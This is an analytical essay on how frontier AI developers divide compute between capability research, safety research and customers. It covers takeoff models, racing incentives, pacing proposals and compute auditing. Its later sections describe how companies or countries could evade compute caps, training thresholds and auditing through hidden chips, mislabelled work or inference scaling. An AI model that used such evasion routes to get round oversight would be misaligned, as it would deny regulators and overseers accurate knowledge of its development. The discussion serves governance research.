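Here ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 20% to 100% is therefore equivalent to about 1.8 years of ordinary growth, and it can happen only once. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points. Its last column allows for diminishing returns by assuming an elasticity of research of one half, which means that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress.

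| Starting share | Gain in research compute from a rise to 100% | Years of growth in the stock with the same effect | Gain in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20× | 3.3 | 4.5× |
| 20% | 5× | 1.8 | 2.2× |
| 27% | 3.7× | 1.4 | 1.9× |
| 50% | 2× | 0.8 | 1.4× |

The 27% is the central estimate of the share for AI chips at the end of 2025, and the 5% is the estimated share for all computing, measured by electricity. Nobody could achieve the 20-fold gain in the first row, because many of the other machines can't train a large model. The last row is close to OpenAI's split in 2025. The five frontier developers' chips roughly quadrupled that year. At that rate, a developer that moved all the chips serving its customers to improving AI would gain about as much as it would from six months of growth.

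A rising share temporarily speeds up the growth of research compute. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the share goes from 20% to 100% over two years, research compute grows 5.6-fold a year during that period, then 2.5-fold a year afterward. Extrapolating from those two years would greatly overestimate later growth.

Chips are also only one source of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after pretraining together had the same effect as increasing training compute more than 30-fold each year. At that rate, a fivefold gain takes less than six months.

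### Customers, capability and safety

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers (i), research that makes AI more capable (x) and safety research (s). The three shares add up to one:

i + x + s = 1

Capability then improves at this pace:

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, and ε is the elasticity of research, which Gan sets at one half. φ is the productivity of research, which rises as AI gets better at helping to do research.

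The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive by the end. Progress speeds up, with the first half of the improvement taking about 15 months and the second half about three.

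The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and the elasticity is an assumption, so the results describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan counts safety work separately, so the 50% corresponds to a research share of 55% as defined here.

With these numbers, the length of the takeoff period in months, T, for any constant capability share x follows from:

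2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

For a share of 0.9, the square root is 0.745 and the last bracket is 1.828. The right side comes to 2.363, which gives 14.9 months.

| Share for capability research | Pace with the same AI and the same total compute | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32× | 33.1 months |
| 25% | 0.71× | 22.1 months |
| 50% | 1× | 18.0 months |
| 90% | 1.34× | 14.9 months |

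A 90% share leaves only 5% for customers, a ninth of what they had, and saves about three months. The pace is 34% higher at any given moment, but the whole period shrinks by only 17% because the faster developer reaches each stage earlier, when it has fewer chips. The same effect limits how much time a developer loses by slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that halving the capability share delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, but would delay it by 7.5 months if compute didn't grow.

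The result isn't very sensitive to the elasticity. A 90% share shortens the period to 13.7 months if the elasticity is 1, so that doubling research compute doubles the pace, and to 15.7 months if it is 0.3. Both calculations keep the period at 18 months for a 50% share. The result depends more on the assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months even when customers get almost none of it.

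### When an early rise fades and when it compounds

Gan's model includes feedback, since better AI makes research faster. But the model stops at a fixed level of capability, so it can't show whether the feedback would keep going by itself. That depends on the return to software research, r. If the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, r has to be above 1 for the feedback to keep going.

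A small example shows what an early rise in the share does on either side of this threshold. Software quality and the total research done so far both start at 1. Each year, AI adds research equal to half the current software quality, and software quality then becomes the total research raised to the power r. If r is 1, the total grows from 1 to 1.5 in the first year, 2.25 in the second and 3.375 in the third.

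If the developer doubles its research share in the first year only, the total reaches 2 instead of 1.5 by the end of that year. The table shows the resulting lead in software quality over a developer that never raised its share.

| Return (r) | Lead after year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Software quality after 5 years without the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 13% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 2.2 |
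| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7.6 |
| 1.07 | 36% | 37% | 38% | 39% | 40% | 9.7 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 68% | 89% | 124% | 188% | 101 |

Below the threshold, the lead fades because ideas get harder to find and the developer in front reaches the harder ones first. At the threshold, the lead lasts but doesn't grow. Well above the threshold, the extra software does more research, so the lead from one year of a higher share almost triples in five years.

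The third row, which uses Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, is technically self-sustaining, but the lead grows by only four percentage points in four years. The estimate's range includes every row of the table, so nobody can yet say whether an early rise would fade or compound. The example also leaves out limits on experiments, which could raise the threshold well above 1.

If the developer keeps the share doubled permanently, AI does twice as much research at every level of software quality. It then makes the same sequence of improvements in half the time, or slightly more than half if the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. But the share doesn't affect the threshold, and Tadepalli's two conditions for a self-sustaining loop don't depend on how much compute the AI researchers have. More compute therefore makes an explosion that is already coming happen sooner, but can't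 cause one if the returns are too low.

Growing chip supplies change the picture below the threshold. Software growth then settles at a rate that depends on the growth of chips and not on the share:

growth rate of software = growth rate of chips × r ÷ (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the two continuous growth rates are equal, so if chips grow 2.5-fold a year, software quality eventually does too. Permanently doubling the share eventually makes software twice as good as it would have been, but its quality then goes back to growing 2.5-fold a year.

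### Turning customers' chips over to AI researchers

When only people could do research, moving chips away from serving customers let a developer run more experiments and larger training runs, but it couldn't hire staff to plan them nearly as fast as it could move the chips. A developer whose agents can do research can also use those chips to run more agents.

The number of research agents could rise sharply. By the rough estimate given earlier, OpenAI's agents used about 1% of its compute in August 2026. If customers use half of its compute, moving all of that to the agents would give OpenAI 51 times as much AI labour but only double its research compute.

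Most of that jump doesn't require taking chips from customers. Suppose agents use 1% of the developer's compute, experiments (including training) use 49%, and customers use the other half. Suppose also that labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, and that agents do all the labour. Splitting the existing research chips evenly, so that agents and experiments each get 25% of compute, would raise research effort 3.6-fold. Taking the customers' half as well and splitting everything evenly would raise it 7.1-fold, only twice as much. The 3.6-fold gain is probably unrealistic for 2026, since OpenAI would surely have moved more chips to its agents if they could have used them that well.

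The main advantage of diversion is speed. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a developer waits nine months for its stock of chips to double, but it can switch the chips it already has to other work in days. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, as Gan notes. Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit them. Chips that specialise in inference are poorly suited to training runs but work well for agents, because running an agent is the same kind of work as answering a customer.

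The value of extra agents depends on how much of the research they can do. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do hold everything else back. Suppose the agents supply ten times as much labour as the human staff, and a company then doubles the compute they run on. At Tadepalli's central value for how easily one task can make up for another (an elasticity of 0.61), the results are:

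| Tasks that agents can do | Research output before, compared with human staff alone | After doubling the agents' compute | Limit with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3× | 4.8× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 11× | 20× | 366× |

Doubling the agents' compute adds only 11% to research output when they can do half the tasks, but 83% when they can do 90% of them. So a developer has little reason to turn customers away to free compute for more agents until AI can do most of the work, when that reason suddenly becomes strong. These gains are upper limits because the model doesn't account for the compute that experiments need.

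More compute for agents has the same effect as better efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, so doubling the agents' compute is worth about nine months of efficiency progress. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, so in most of them extra compute would ease the tighter constraint, but the gain would be one-time.

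### Davidson's model of the takeoff

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), combines investment and feedback. It estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do all of them requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, and in the median simulation the transition takes three years.

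In the model, people invest more as AI becomes more useful. Some of the money buys more chips or better software, and some pays for training runs to use a larger fraction of existing chips. Davidson considers this last effect central to any takeoff of less than a year, because nobody can build enough new chips that quickly.

The share of AI chips used for a single training run starts much lower than the shares above. Training GPT-4.5 perhaps used 65,000 chips, or a little over 1% of the AI chips running at the end of 2024. If the largest run's share grew to 12%, training compute would rise tenfold, which is one of the four tenfold increases that Davidson thinks are necessary.

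The other three would have to come from chips and software. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and software improves fourfold, effective compute grows tenfold a year and rises 10,000-fold in four years. With the tenfold rise in the largest run's share, the same growth takes three years. A rising share can thus make a short takeoff noticeably shorter, but most of the growth still has to come from chips and software.

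### AI 2027's allocation and what has happened since

AI 2027's April 2025 compute forecast includes a detailed guess about how a leading developer would divide its compute during a rapid takeoff, using OpenAI as the example.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
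| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI agents doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| **Research share** | **65%** | **68%** | **70%** | **77%** | **83%** |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring of AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average compute (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

Even in this scenario, which ends with superintelligent AI, the research share rises only 1.3-fold. The developer's total compute rises 60-fold, so nearly all of the 77-fold growth in research compute comes from more chips. During 2027, the research share rises from 77% to 83%, while AI's speedup of research grows from 4-fold to 2,000-fold, almost entirely because the AI gets better.

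The bigger change is within research. In AI 2027, experiments go from 4% of compute to 35%, because AI researchers produce ideas much faster than the developer can test them. Agents never get more than 6%, since giving them more would add to an already abundant supply of labour and leave fewer chips for experiments. If the developer also gave its agents all the customers' chips in early 2027, their share would rise from 6% to 26%, and it could run about 1.3 million copies instead of 300,000. AI 2027 evidently assumes this wouldn't be worth it.

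The forecast of total compute has held up well. The leading developer was forecast to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and OpenAI went from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million that year. The forecast of compute spending was too low, at $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

The split has been less accurate, at least for OpenAI. The company's research share went from about 74% in 2024 to about 50% in 2025, while AI 2027 expected a slight rise. Anthropic has come closer to the forecast. According to figures from its filing that Gan reports, paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% includes free users and internal use as well as research, so the true research share is lower. Still, it could easily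 be near the 70% that AI 2027 projected for 2026. (The real figures are shares of spending and AI 2027's are shares of computing, so small differences mean little.)

AI 2027 probably also underestimated the share of compute that went to experiments in 2024. It estimated that training runs used 40% and experiments 4%. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending that year. Some of the rest went to large training runs for models that OpenAI never released, and AI 2027 would count those runs as training. But if experiments already took much more than 4%, a developer can't raise their share ninefold, and that part of the speed-up would be smaller than projected.

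### What customers contribute

The calculations so far leave out the chips bought with revenue from customers. Suppose a developer starts with 1 million chips, and each chip serving customers earns enough in a year to buy three more. The developer's stock grows 2.5-fold a year if half of its chips serve customers, but only 1.3-fold if a tenth do. The table shows the number of research chips in both cases and in a third, where investors pay for half of the growth when half the chips serve customers, and add the same number of chips per existing chip at any other split.

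| Research share | Who pays for growth | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Customers, or customers and investors | 0.50 million | 1.25 million | 3.1 million | 7.8 million |
| 90% | Customers | 0.90 million | 1.17 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 90% | Customers and investors | 0.90 million | 1.71 million | 3.2 million | 6.2 million |

Without investors, the developer that favours research has fewer research chips than the other within a year, but with investors it stays ahead for two years. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, so investors clearly matter. But they are betting on future customers, and might stop funding a company that gave those customers up.

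Developers contract for most of their compute years ahead, so one that diverted chips from customers to research would not lose the chips at once, but it would still have to pay for them. If it expected the software loop to become self-sustaining within a year, it might decide that the lost revenue didn't matter. If the return to software research turned out to be below 1, its lead would fade while the lost revenue continued to slow its chip purchases.

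Customers also help developers learn, because they bring problems that no researcher would think of. Safety research benefits too. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the normal safety share needs no dedicated compute, partly because developers can study the models they have deployed. How much a developer learns probably depends more on the variety of its customers than on the number of chips serving them. At the end of 2025, a tenth of OpenAI's compute was about 170,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half its total a year earlier. A company could therefore greatly reduce the share of compute that serves customers and still learn from them. But if it kept its newest models to itself, it would learn little about how those models behave in use.

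The strongest objection to watching research's share of compute is that total compute can matter more, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. A developer whose compute quadruples in a year can cut its research share from 50% to 12.5% over that year and still have as much research compute as before.

The potential for fast progress keeps growing even when the share is zero. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to stop capability research while their compute keeps doubling every six months. One is six months behind. If it broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the other stopped. After a two-year pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have 16 times as much compute. The time doesn't fall further partly because the country that is behind also learns from the leader's published and leaked methods, and more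 chips don't speed up that learning.

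## What pushes the research share up or down

A developer gets the most from its chips when one more chip would be worth as much in research as in serving customers. Suppose an extra chip would earn $20,000 a year from customers, but would add $30,000 to the developer's expected future profits if used for research. Moving chips to research would then make the company more valuable. The gap narrows as more chips move, because the developer has to turn away better-paying customers and its researchers are left with weaker ideas.

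Small changes in the value of research or of serving customers can shift the research share a lot. Suppose a developer divides its chips evenly between the two, and quadrupling the chips in either use doubles its value. If customers become willing to pay 20% more, the best research share falls from 50% to 41%. If better AI researchers make research 20% more valuable, the share rises to 59%. If both happen, it stays at 50%. A stronger model often has both effects, since customers pay more for it and it is better at research, so its effect on the share depends on which value grows faster.

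### Demand, scarce chips and investors

When chips are plentiful, a developer can rent more for both research and customers, but in a shortage, each chip it uses for research is one it can't use to serve customers. In 2026 demand was strong and chips were scarce. As Gan notes, Anthropic says in its share-sale filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. In the third quarter Anthropic spent about $5 billion on expensive short-term contracts.

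Even so, Anthropic put most of its compute into research. In the first half of the year it earned at least $5 of revenue for each dollar of compute that served customers. If the customers it couldn't serve would have paid at a similar rate, Anthropic must expect a very high return on research. But they might have paid much less, because the average includes its best customers. Anthropic has also told investors that AI may soon dramatically speed up its progress, which would make each research chip more valuable.

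How developers divide their chips between research and serving customers depends partly on how patient their investors are. A dollar of profit two years away is worth 83 cents today to an investor who wants a 10% yearly return, but only 59 cents to one who wants 30%. Impatient investors therefore push developers to use more chips for customers and fewer for research. Investors who pay for growth and tolerate losses have let developers spend more on research than their revenue alone would allow.

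Some of Anthropic's investors also supply its computing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies earn rent on the chips Anthropic uses whether the chips do research or serve customers, but only serving customers brings in marketplace sales, which gives the companies a reason to prefer it to research. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company or earns through each, so outsiders can't tell how strong this incentive is.

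### Erdil's argument for an even split

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argued that training and inference should take similar amounts of compute. A developer can often get equally good answers by training a model more or by letting it compute for longer on each question. It can also train a smaller model on more data than usual, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer.

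As a rule of thumb, Erdil assumed that ten times as much training compute allows a developer to use a tenth as much inference compute. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could then switch to 10 units for each. Its customers would get the same performance, and its total would fall from 101 units to 20.

The exchange rate doesn't have to be one for one. If multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^α, the cheapest split is:

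training share = α ÷ (α + β)

If ten times the training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of 100, α is 2 and β is 1, so training should get two-thirds of the compute. One use should get ten times as much as the other only if α is ten times β, or the reverse, and the evidence Erdil reviewed doesn't support that. The formula doesn't include the number of customers, so in this argument a surge in demand increases both training and inference without changing the split.

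The argument assumes that developers can predict demand and can still trade one kind of compute for the other at their present scale. Erdil thought it would most plausibly fail if developers ran out of known ways to reduce inference compute, because inference could then take most of the compute.

A bigger limitation is that the argument covers only the training of models that customers use, a small part of research. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about a quarter as much as its inference. Its roughly even split in 2025 was between inference and all research, including experiments, so it is weak evidence for Erdil's prediction.

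### Racing

Competition makes research more valuable, because the first developer to build a better model can take customers from the others. It can also shift chips from research to serving customers, since a customer who is turned away may go to a rival and stay there.

Gan models the first effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three developers each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have. When they race, each puts 50% of its compute into capability research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. If they all followed the rule that is best for the three together, the share would fall to 0.06% and the period would last 69 months. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the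 best share is 7.7%.

The difference comes from what each developer counts as a gain or a loss. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly chances of catastrophe added together) by 0.0025. A racing developer needs a reduction of 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize and 0.005 from ignoring the danger to the other two developers.

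Restraint by one developer reduces the risk much less than a common rule. If one cuts its share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three cut their shares to 0.06%, the probability falls to 6%. In the main version of the model, more competitors make the race faster. Each developer chooses a share of 11% when there are two developers and 95%, the maximum allowed, when there are four or five.

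These results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three developers would choose 50%, and took the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The developers in the model also ignore customer revenue during the race, and in practice that revenue is a major reason the research share isn't higher.

### Proposals to slow down

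In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not propose a particular limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with four options:

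- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making developers use all their compute for customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research.
- A rule that AI research may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
- A limit on the risk each company creates, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors judging it.

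Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause but wants development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve later ones. Amodei would also let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

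Anthropic has taken several steps of its own, such as bringing in outside evaluators. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research.

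The AI Futures Project estimated what such measures would achieve. In the table, the estimates for the first three measures come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the one for the cap comes from Dean and Larsen.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
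| 14-day wait for every new model during takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

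The training delay has such a small effect because research continues. Anthropic can still run experiments, generate data and improve its existing models, and it can use the idle chips for some of this work. The run will then start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

A crude calculation gives a similar figure even if those chips sit idle. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the elasticity of research progress with respect to compute is one half, losing that 10% slows progress by about 5%, which is a delay of about two days over six weeks. This leaves out the help researchers would have had from the new model during those weeks. Lifland also thinks the published estimate is slightly too low.

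A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every generation of models. Researchers always work with older AI, so each new model arrives a little later and the delays add up. The faster AI is improving, the more ability researchers give up by using a model that is two weeks old. A cap, however, slows research as soon as it takes effect. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly favour caps but would ideally combine the two.

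### The critics' case

Some critics think Anthropic's measures are far too weak. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that this would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its safety standard remains "woefully inadequate".

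Others question the motive or the idea itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that an earlier call by Anthropic to slow down came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. Delaying a training run can also free chips for paying customers, so during a chip shortage a delay may cost a company less than it seems to. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing but complains that nobody knows what it would involve.

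Slowing down could also let China catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. If China used 60% of its compute for research, the United States could match that amount with less than 7% of its own. But American compute is split among competing companies, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't.

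### What an outsider would need to see

Chip counts and electricity bills show how much compute a company has, but not what the company uses it for. Dean and Larsen propose job records that would list the chip type and details that reveal each job's purpose. For research, these details are the owner, the code, the data and the agent that started the job. For customer requests, they are the customer's account, the model, the amount of text processed and, if the customer's terms allow the company to keep it, the conversation. Companies might publish the totals every two weeks and have an outside auditor check them.

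In the paper's example, a company without a limit uses 66% of its compute for capability research. That includes 2% for customer conversations that the company later trains on, so the paper's definition is slightly wider than the one used here.

An auditor can recognise an ordinary pretraining run fairly easily, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model. Reinforcement learning and the work of research agents are harder to recognise because both are largely inference. Even an auditor who could perfectly separate training from inference would therefore miss much of the research.

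Limits on training alone have the same weakness. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* examines a proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers might get around the ban by using more computing for each answer a model gives.

Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, since the same experiment can serve both. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should publish nearly all the code and results from the compute they count as safety research. A company would then gain little by counting capability work as safety research, because its rivals could read it.

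A dishonest company could also use chips it leaves out of its records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research therefore needs verified compute records, including waiting periods that aren't defined in terms of compute. Invoices from cloud companies would be a useful cross-check, but Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic did not file its compute contracts with its first share-sale documents.

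Dean and Larsen consider basic logging too easy to cheat. Even with the stronger auditing they propose, a company reporting a research share of 15% could have a share of 21%, if the 6% error they give for that auditing means six percentage points.

Checking how another country uses its computing power is harder still. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) says that the technical tools aren't ready, so a treaty today to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres.

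### How growth erodes a cap

A cap on the research share constrains research less as total compute grows. The table shows a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 15% while its total compute doubles every six months.

| Months after the cap starts | Research compute, compared with just before the cap | Cap needed to stop research compute growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23× | 15% |
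| 6 | 0.47× | 7.5% |
| 12 | 0.94× | 3.8% |
| 18 | 1.9× | 1.9% |
| 24 | 3.8× | 0.9% |

After about a year under the cap on its research share, the company has as much research compute as it had before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that a developer starting a year late could match the original pace of research with a quarter of the usual share. A regulator could instead cap the amount of research compute, but better software would still let the company do more research with the same amount.

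A pledge of a fixed amount of compute also becomes a smaller share as a company's total compute grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, over four years. If that meant 20% of the roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents it had at the end of that year, the pledge equaled about 1% of what OpenAI had two years later.

Compute growth also makes it harder for countries to maintain a pause, because a country that cheats can catch up faster. In Gan's illustrative model, two countries can sustain a pause for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.
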